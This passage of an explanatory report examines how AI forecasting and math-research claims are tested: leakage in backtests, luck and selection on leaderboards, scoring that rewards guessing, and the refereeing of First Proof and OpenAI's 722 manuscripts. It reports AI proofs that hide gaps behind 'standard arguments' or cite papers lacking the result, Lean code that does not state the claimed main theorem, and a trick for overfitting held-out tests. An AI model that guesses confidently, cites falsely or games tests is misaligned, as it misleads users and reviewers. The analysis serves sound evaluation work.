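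Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems still take their forecasts largely from prediction markets. It cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and explained one forecast by saying it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. Rates were cut, but there are only about eight scheduled decisions a year, and a bold forecaster can easily look better than a cautious one over so few events. Matching superforecasters is also a different achievement from beating the market price.

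Companies on both sides of the comparison between AI and human forecasters have a commercial interest in the result. Good Judgment says it has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, among others, sell AI forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains why a forecaster who doubted AI in 2025 now thinks it is close to the best human forecasters, and discloses work with Preseen. Customers don't need to trust either side about the tournaments, because the organizers collected the forecasts before the outcomes and scored them by the same rules, but results from private client work lack these safeguards.

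### Practicing on the past

A professional forecaster has to wait weeks or months to find out whether she was right. An AI model can practice much faster because its knowledge stops at some date. A developer can ask it about an event after that date, let it read only news from before the event, and tell it the outcome as soon as it answers. People can't practice this way on events they already know about, because they can't forget what happened. Developers use the same method to run tests, called backtests, without waiting for new outcomes.

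Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a forecasting system from 1,568 past events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model receives a question and a past date. It can search for articles dated no later than that day, read them and run calculations before it gives its probabilities. It then moves to a later date and forecasts the same event again with more news available.

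The training events began and ended between June 2025 and the end of February 2026, and the test events between March and the end of May 2026. Keeping the periods separate prevents a model from learning the outcome of a test event during training. The training set contains 5,325 forecast dates, but they belong to only 1,338 events, and all the forecasts for one event share a single outcome. Forecasting the same event repeatedly gives a model more practice at research but no new evidence about how often such events happen.

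Ye and colleagues first tested twelve models without training them. All twelve forecast better when they had tools to search the news. With these tools, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's history to 0.606 in the last third, while their score without the tools stayed about the same. Most questions had more than two possible answers, so these figures are not comparable with ForecastBench's.

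Ye and colleagues then trained a model on records of how AI agents had researched and forecast the training events. On the later test events, the trained model had a better Brier score and was right more often than the same model before training. This is good evidence that practice on past events can improve forecasts of later ones. The experiment, which they present as a proof of concept, doesn't show whether the model became better at judging evidence or only at finding it.

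Levy had more success training models on market prices than on outcomes. Levy first trained a model on the outcomes of past questions from two forecasting websites, letting it read Wikipedia pages as they stood on the date of the forecast. In the market-price experiment, a very small model practiced on 512 popular Polymarket questions and was rewarded for coming close to the current price. It ended up closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Levy measured success by agreement with the market, so the result shows that the small model learned to imitate traders, but not that it predicted events more accurately.

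### When the answer leaks

Practice and tests on past events depend on hiding the outcomes from the forecaster. Researchers call it leakage when information about an outcome reaches the forecaster anyway, which can make a poor forecaster look excellent.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 used a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known yet. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer must be no, without any information about her health or her death in 2022.

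Paleka and colleagues found that a model could deduce the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier set and at least 10% in another. Testers can prevent this by using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date and contained later information. Another was an old article about how the Electoral College works, which probably ranked highly only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A model that saw this article could guess that something important would happen on that date, even though the article itself contained no later information.

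A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. They note that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports of a possible visit. They recommend testing models on events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release if possible.

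If a model learns during training who won an election and then practices on a question about the earlier primaries, it can work out the answer without forecasting. Developers can order the questions by date, but then the model always knows what happened just before each event, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a backtest designed to prevent most of these leaks. Its 287 questions are all asked as if on July 1, 2026. Many are about scheduled announcements, for example whether Britain's next growth figure would be higher than the last. For these, an AI system finds the announcement in a calendar published before July 1, and a fixed rule sets the number in the question, so the outcome cannot influence the choice of announcement or the number.

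One of the two sources the models can search is an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler saved before July 1. The crawler's date is safer than the date printed on a page because a website can update an article without changing its printed date. Forecast-Dojo relies on the printed date when there is one, so it is more exposed to this problem, although Ye and colleagues also screened their events for leaks.

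The other source is the live web. An AI reviewer reads each page first and blocks it if it contains anything published after July 1 or if its timing is unclear. The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer. In an earlier system, the reviewer knew the answer and blocked a genuine forecast of an award nomination because the forecast was correct. Removing good forecasts would make the task unfairly hard.

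FABench's reviewer blocked 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had the same reviewer examine 3,087 pages more carefully, it found only 14 containing later information that it had wrongly let through. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that models gained from the archive and the web together, which is a more independent sign that leaks had little effect. If leaked answers on the web had caused most of the improvement, the archive would have helped much less.

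Wang and colleagues disclose that some questions in this first set were written by people or systems that could see the outcomes. Most of the models also came out after July 1, so the test relies partly on their stated cutoffs. But without search tools, even the best model did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, so the models had probably not learned many of the answers in training.

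### Can users trust the probabilities?

FABench also measured calibration. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Claude Opus 5.5.

With only 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have some gaps by chance. If her forecasts were spread evenly over the ten groups, the average gap would be about six points. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore about as good as this test could show, while that of Claude Opus 5.5 is too large to put down to chance. Yet the two models were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18. Someone who only wants to know which events are more likely could use either, but someone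 deciding how much to spend on insurance would be safer with GPT-6 Astra's probabilities. (GPT-6 Astra declined to answer a few questions, mostly about politics, and Wang and colleagues left those out of its score.)

Training a model to give calibrated probabilities does not replace research, because a model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. FABench included two models that their developers had trained for calibration, which answered without searching for news and did little better than always saying 50%. Among the eight models that could search, those that read more pages per question generally gained more from searching. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search tools, but with them it read less than one page per question, and several other models matched or overtook it.

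Search tools did not help when the public evidence was misleading. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always said 50%, whether or not they had search tools. In one case, published predictions of a film's opening weekend were all too high, and the models that found them repeated the mistake.

The subject of a question also mattered more than the choice among the leading models. With both sources available, the five best models scored between 57 and 58 on the Brier Index. Average scores across all models ranged from 49 on culture to 63 on health, with weather at 50. The exact figures are uncertain because some subjects had as few as 13 questions, but the pattern fits Li and colleagues' finding that scores vary more by topic than by model. Human weather forecasters are most reliable a day or so ahead, so the models' poor result on weather does not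 contradict the forecasters' good record. An AI system's overall score is therefore a weak guide to how much to trust it on a particular subject, even when the score comes from real events and nobody has leaked the answers.

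## How can many tries make luck look like skill?

An investor gets an email from a stranger who predicts that the stock market will rise next month, and it does. The next email predicts a fall, and the market falls. After ten correct predictions in a row, she is ready to give him her savings. She doesn't know that he started by writing to 1,024 people, telling half of them that the market would rise and half that it would fall. Each month he dropped everyone who had seen a wrong prediction and split the rest in half again. This left 512 people after the first month, 256 after the second and only her after the tenth.

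*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes this fraud. The investor's evidence is real, since every prediction came before the outcome and could be checked against the market. Someone who guessed ten times would have one chance in 1,024 of being right every time. But the stranger made 1,024 different series of guesses, so one was certain to be perfect, and nobody reported the ones that failed.

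Bailey and colleagues advise investors to ask for a record so long that faking it would cost more than the fraud could earn. Email makes this difficult, because the stranger only needs to double the mailing list for each extra correct prediction. With about a million addresses, the stranger could send one person twenty correct predictions in a row.

### The best of many

The same thing can happen without any dishonesty. If 100 equally good forecasters enter a contest, one of them will still come first. Bailey and colleagues give an approximate formula for how good the best of N entrants will look when they differ only by luck, measured in standard errors above the average:

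expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(x) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability x, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 entrants, the formula gives about 2.5. A forecaster chosen before the contest would do that well by luck less than 1% of the time, but luck alone would give the winner about that score on average.

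Luck can decide who wins a forecasting contest even when the forecasters differ in ability. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The best forecaster always knew the true probabilities, and the worst was typically off by 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the most accurate one never won.

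The most accurate forecasters gave almost the same probabilities, so they got almost the same score. The others missed in different directions, and a few happened to miss toward what occurred. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, which is worse, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, so among dozens of such people, several will probably do it.

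Aldous's model exaggerates this effect if real forecasters read the same news and make the same mistakes. When he made all the forecasters less accurate, the better ones won more often. A contest also works fairly well for comparing two people. In the simulations, someone who was typically off by 10 points beat someone who was typically off by 15 about 78% of the time.

Rankings can change quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions a season. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the ten humans who led in spring 2026 were in the top ten partway through the summer. An AI system from the company Preseen had fallen from third place to 40th.

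### How many questions it takes to show skill

Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.01 better than the market's. On each question, the difference between the two scores depends mostly on the outcome, so it varies widely. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the average difference over n questions has a standard error of 0.1/√n.

By the usual 5% standard, the forecaster has to finish at least 1.96 standard errors ahead. To have an 80% chance of doing so (80% power), she needs a true advantage of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Therefore:

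0.01 = 2.8 × 0.1/√n, so n = 784

A forecaster who answers one independent question a day would need a little over two years, while one who predicts only the Federal Reserve's eight scheduled interest-rate decisions a year would need 98. So fast feedback matters to outsiders even if the forecaster learns nothing from it.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) made a similar calculation for AI forecasting contests and found that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392 questions. They assumed a standard deviation of 0.15, which is correct if a forecaster differs from the market by 15 percentage points on events that are really toss-ups. They also used a less demanding test that looked only for an advantage. The stricter test would require 1,764 questions under the same assumption. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes a quarter as many questions, or 348 by their method. FutureSearch,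 a company that sells AI forecasts, similarly estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

These numbers apply to a single forecaster chosen in advance. The table shows the expected apparent advantage of the best of several entrants if none of them is better than the market. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent luck.

| Entrants | Best result, in standard errors | Apparent Brier advantage over 100 questions | Over 784 questions |
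|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.033 | 0.012 |

If 100 entrants each answered 784 questions, the luckiest would appear to have almost exactly the advantage the calculation was meant to detect. Dividing the 5% standard among the 100 entrants would raise the requirement to about 1,870 questions. Over 100 questions, luck alone would produce a lead of 0.025, which is larger than the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025.

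### Did anyone on ForecastBench beat the market?

ForecastBench is a good place to apply this reasoning because hundreds of systems have entered it and half its questions have a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, compared 527 entrants with the market, using results up to August 11, 2026. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

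If 527 entrants had no advantage, a test with a 2.5% chance of wrongly identifying each as a winner would produce about 13 false winners, so some correction is necessary. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard when few are strong. To be the only winner among 527, an entrant would need a result that luck would produce less than about once in 10,000 tries.

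Two entrants came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. Cassi AI's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.017. An entrant with no real advantage would have had a 0.4% chance of doing as well as the first and a 1.7% chance of doing as well as the second. Dominus estimates that about 90 entrants could plausibly be as good as the market, so luck alone would make about two of them look better than the market.

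Dominus corrected wins and losses separately. Pooling them would probably have let both entrants pass, because the hundreds of clear losses would have relaxed the standard for everyone. With about 440 pooled findings, however, a 5% error rate allows 22 false ones, which could easily include both wins. The separate correction is therefore better for identifying who beat the market.

Dominus also argues that these two entrants should be judged without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is right in principle. If a friend names one lottery number before the draw and it wins, nobody needs to correct for the numbers she didn't name. The superforecasters have a good claim to this treatment, since ForecastBench chose them as its human standard from the start. But they had only 57 market questions with known outcomes. Judging by the spread of their results,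 they would have needed about 110 for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage as large as the one they showed.

Cassi's claim is weaker because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July for ranking so high on market questions, and many of the results behind that ranking were presumably also in the August data. Only questions that resolved after the July post could provide an independent test.

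### What copying the price would score

Dominus also calculated the score of an entrant that submitted the market price it had been shown without changing it. The institute's own documents confirm the ingredients. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The rest of the calculation uses the difficulty adjustment and the ten-day-old prices that Bastani and colleagues describe. On the day forecasts were due, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769. The older prices scored about 0.0076 worse, so copying them would give 0.0845, or 70.93 on the Brier Index.

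On that scale, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, while 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.93 or less. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

Dominus describes the 442 losers as having done worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price from the day forecasts were due. Some entrants may have improved on the earlier price and still lost to the later one. Dominus also doesn't make clear whether the 527 include runs that got no price at all. The leaderboard count avoids the first problem because it uses the earlier price, and three-quarters of the entries still failed to beat that price.

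A forecaster's score on the index can also change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Their advantage over the market was the same, but the set of questions used to convert that advantage to the index had become harder.

### Backtests, test sets and leaderboards

Investment research has the same problem on a larger scale because a computer can test thousands of strategies on old prices in an afternoon. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but a ratio measured on one year of old prices has a standard error of about 1. According to Bailey and colleagues, a researcher who tests ten worthless strategies this way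 can expect the best to show a ratio of 1.57.

The more years of data a test uses, the more strategies it takes for luck to produce a good result. If someone tries 45 independent worthless strategies on five years of prices, the best one can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years of prices, seven strategies are enough.

Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 trading rules on about four years of random prices, which no rule could predict. The rules differed in the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The test was wrong because it did not account for the rule having been picked as the best of 8,800.

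*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a way to adjust a strategy's Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. In effect, the adjustment compares the strategy with the best result expected from that many worthless strategies instead of with zero. The method is sensible, but it requires an honest count of the attempts, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report.

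Even a final test on held-back data can make luck look like skill if the developer keeps returning to it. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers, each set should get about 50% right, and the best should get about 54%. Because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, a developer who sees only the scores can do better still by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100 sets. The vote would get about 60% of the test questions right, but only about 50% of any new ones.

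Public rankings of AI models are vulnerable to this kind of selection. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't like. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

If all 27 versions had been equally good, the one with the highest score would have looked about two standard errors better than it was. Some were probably better than others, and a company has good reason to release the version that users prefer. But it is a mistake to use the same votes both to choose a version and to report how good it is. New votes on the chosen version would give a fair score.

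### Can trading profits prove that AI can forecast?

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the founder of Preseen had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. Both claims came from the companies themselves, and the post's author believed them.

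If the account is complete, luck alone could hardly explain the Kalshi profit. With fair bets, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most about one in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. But other people's attempts count too. If a million customers each tried it with $35, up to 17 could succeed by luck, and only they would have a success to present at a conference. Skill is still the likelier explanation, because few customers would keep risking almost everything they had won.

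The stock-market claim is harder to judge because the post doesn't give the period or how much the portfolio's value varied. Suppose returns typically vary by 16% a year and the 25% lead took one year. The lead would then be about 1.6 standard errors, the same as the expected best of ten portfolios chosen without skill.

AI traders did much worse in a test that reported every participant's results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite this experiment, in which six leading AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their money on Kalshi, and the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. These were general models rather than specialized systems like Preseen's or FutureSearch's, so their losses don't refute those companies' claims, but they show why one successful account is a poor guide to how AI traders perform in general.

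For the profits to count as good evidence, each company would have to publish:

- every bet or trade, with its time, price and size, including those still open;
- every account and version of the system it ran, including any it closed;
- all deposits, withdrawals and fees, and any decisions that people made or overruled;
- the start date, and when the company chose it.

An AI that bets on hundreds of markets a week makes thousands of bets in seven months. That would be enough for the sample-size calculation if the bets didn't all depend on a few events. Outsiders could then compare the system's probabilities with the prices it paid. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit depends on the size and timing of bets as well as forecasting skill. A fast system can also earn money by finding small, neglected markets before anyone else. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that he could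 not do this again because his AI had already taken the easy money.

### Making every attempt count

Locking in predictions before the outcome is known is the easiest remedy to enforce. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that teams have 24 hours to answer each new set of questions, and their forecasts are published a day later. In Foresight Arena, each forecaster posts a coded fingerprint of its predictions on a public blockchain and reveals the predictions after the deadline. The forecaster can't change the predictions without changing the fingerprint, and rivals can't copy them before the reveal.

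Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that such a record cannot be selectively reported, but this is only true of a single account. Anyone can join with a new blockchain address, so one person could enter a hundred forecasters and later advertise the best. The other ninety-nine would remain public, but nothing would connect them to their owner. To count attempts reliably, organizers need to know who is behind each entry, or at least limit how many entries a person can make.

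New questions can help separate skill from luck even when nobody knows how many attempts came before. An investor who picks a strategy from a thousand backtests can judge it only by its later results. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters passed a similar test by staying accurate in the years after their selection.

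The investor with the ten correct emails could also ask for ten more predictions. If she were the only person left on the list, the stranger would have one chance in 1,024 of guessing them all correctly. But if he had started with a million addresses, about 1,000 people would now have seen ten correct predictions, and he could run the scheme on them again. She should ask him to publish each prediction under his own name, so that he can't tell half his readers the market will rise and the other half it will fall.

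## How do AI research claims fare when someone checks them?

The stranger who emailed stock predictions lost nothing when he was wrong, because he stopped writing to anyone who had seen a mistake. Developers often test AI models in a similar way, giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know."

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model with probability q of being right earns q points on average by answering, so answering scores higher on average than declining even if q is only 1%. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring rewards models for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including MATH, GPQA and SWE-bench. It also says that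 the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones.

Guessing can raise a model's score substantially. If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it will get about ten of the guesses right and score about 70. A model that also answers 60 correctly but abstains on the other 40 will score 60 and rank lower.

### The price of a wrong answer

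The obvious repair is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns q − (1 − q)k on average, which is more than zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds c should therefore set:

penalty for a wrong answer = c/(1 − c)

Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of one, three and nine points, respectively. With a one-point penalty, the score of the model that guessed 40 answers would fall from 70 to 40, while the model that declined to guess would keep its 60.

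Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence target in the instructions so that a model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. They also want the penalties added to the main tests that developers already use, because a separate honesty test would leave those tests still rewarding guesses. Whatever the target, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds it. A tester could therefore ask the same questions with several targets and see whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

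The penalty k works only if the grader detects wrong answers, and some tests use AI models as graders. If the grader accepts a share f of wrong answers, each wrong answer scores f − (1 − f)k on average, which is no longer a loss once f reaches the target c. The single AI judge in Iyengar's test on MATH-500 accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. With that judge and a 50% target, a model would gain slightly from guessing even if it had no chance of being right.

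### First Proof's third batch

The mathematicians who run First Proof used both penalties and much better graders in their third round, in October 2026. They collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a solution of at most twelve pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each AI system got one attempt per question, and the referees did not know which system had written which proof. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. About thirty experts then met for two days to grade the results.

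According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof needed an average of at least 0.5 to pass. A system scored zero on any problem it declined to answer. If a hopeless proof gets −1 and a perfect one gets 1, submitting has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of success is above about 50%.

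The table shows the results. Its last two columns give a simplified score that adds one point for each pass and subtracts one or three points for each failure.

| System | Passed | Failed | Declined | Total with a one-point penalty | Total with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −14 |
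| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |

Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved one problem fewer than the academic system MerLean but would rank above it with either penalty. Three of Siege's five proofs were correct, compared with four of MerLean's ten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the design accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. But Siege's caution had a downside, because other systems solved all five problems it declined.

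Humanize, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved no problems. First Proof (2026) reports that every answer Humanize submitted contained major errors. A scoring penalty can make a system cautious only if the system can detect when its proof is weak.

Systems could submit only once, but they could try repeatedly before answering. ProofCouncil, which calls several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, cost $1,888 for the ten problems. Running GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. ProofCouncil produced two more correct proofs, at about $926 in extra spending each, although some of the gain may have come from its use of a stronger version, GPT-6 Astra Pro.

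Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A system that passes nine of ten could have a long-run rate from about 56% to almost 100%, and for seven of ten, the range is about 35% to 93%. But the result is far stronger evidence than a persuasive proof that a system's developer selected, because First Proof set the problems, ran the systems itself and published the failures.

The referees also assessed citations and writing, not just correctness. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for their writing.

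### What survived review in the earlier batches

The first batch of problems, in February 2026, had much looser rules. *First Proof* (2026) presented the ten problems as a preliminary experiment, not yet a benchmark. Anyone could work on them for a week with any amount of human help, and the organizers did not formally grade the answers.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on February 14. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought a sixth, on problem 2, was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The count of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts, not a referee panel's verdict.

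It is also unclear how many attempts the model made to produce those five. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. They also asked for clearer explanations after hearing from experts. OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The model may well have found five correct proofs, but the exercise gives little evidence of how often a single attempt would produce one.

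First Proof ran the second batch itself. Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems, and at least two referees graded each solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Seven of the problems had at least one solution that passed. *From Solvers to Research* warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system, because it combines the best results of all four.

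Referees in that batch could pass a solution with an error if they were so sure an expert could fix it that they did not need to see the correction. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that this left some scores uncertain. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems, and ProofCouncil solved six or seven.

The referees often found that a solution gave great detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest one. Some solutions attributed a crucial step to "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain the result. One failed proof relied on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. Another was an attempt to prove the opposite of the correct answer. A non-expert would find these faults hard to notice because the detailed parts make the whole proof look careful.

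Abouzaid and colleagues also published the instructions that OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This may encourage persistence, but it leaves no room for the model to report that it has failed. Wrong proofs in that batch also carried no penalty.

By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second. The systems had probably improved, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the batches because the problems and the scoring both changed. The second batch also excluded problems that several leading models could solve in a preliminary test, which made it harder than a random sample of similar problems.

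First Proof paid for the checking in both formal batches with grants and donations, including unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The referees in the second batch received modest research funding for what one organizer, Lauren Williams, called "a painful, thankless task". In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs cost $36 to produce. Experts spent about thirteen working days grading them, assuming the model's share of the two-day meeting matched its share of the submissions.

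### Ten selected results, then 722 manuscripts

First Proof's failures are public, but developers have usually announced only their successes. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, which it called a selection, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that each had cost less than $2,000 but that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Even if every proof were correct, a model that solved ten of twelve problems would be much more reliable than one that solved ten of a thousand.

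Critics also objected to the proofs for reasons that had little to do with their correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes mathematicians who wanted OpenAI held to the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and planned small updates to the paper.

On October 6, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had tried its internal model on about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them.

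The success rate was therefore about 9%, or less if only complete solutions count. That is impressive for unsolved research problems, but users should expect the model to fail on about nine in ten similar problems. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so the rate may not hold for other collections. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes a fairer sample, in which testers draw conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers.

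Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Because one error undermined all three papers, their agreement was not independent support for their results.

OpenAI had revised fourteen other manuscripts by October 9, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%.

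This rate is low, but it counts only faults that someone found in the first three days, so it misses any in manuscripts that nobody had read by then. The true rate of serious errors could be close to 0.4%, the share withdrawn, or several times higher.

About 45% of the papers in the collection came with code that the proof assistant Lean can check, which gives better evidence for those papers. Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers had no such code. This is very weak evidence that Lean would have caught the error, because there were only three papers and they shared the same mistake.

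By mid-November, closer inspection had also found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title could easily have assumed it did.

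Xena reported that people had not yet run all the necessary tests for many of the other theorems, and gave no reason to expect failures.

### Who reads 722 papers?

In the second First Proof batch, thirty referees spent two days checking 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking the roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code would take about 600 days of expert time. It could take much longer, since First Proof limited its solutions to twelve pages and chose referees who already knew the subject.

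OpenAI paid to produce the 722 papers, but most of the work of reading them falls to mathematicians who did not ask for them. The Human Mathematics Association (人类数学协会) made this complaint the day after the release and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The company said that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors or withdraw papers it could not repair. Researchers normally treat preprints this way, but they rarely post so many at once.

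Lean code moves much of the checking work back to the developer, whose computers handle the details, but people still have to check the definitions. Xena gives the example of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Running the code can also require a powerful computer. To compile the Fermat proof, the same author had to borrow an Anthropic machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

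### When the answer key is wrong

Questions with a single correct answer are far easier to grade than proofs, but someone has to produce the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer was a number that a model could not easily guess, and a computer could check the model's response against it.

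GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The best open-weight model in the test got 27. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once in each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra scored lower in the first marking because its answers differed from the answer key on several more problems. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in each case.

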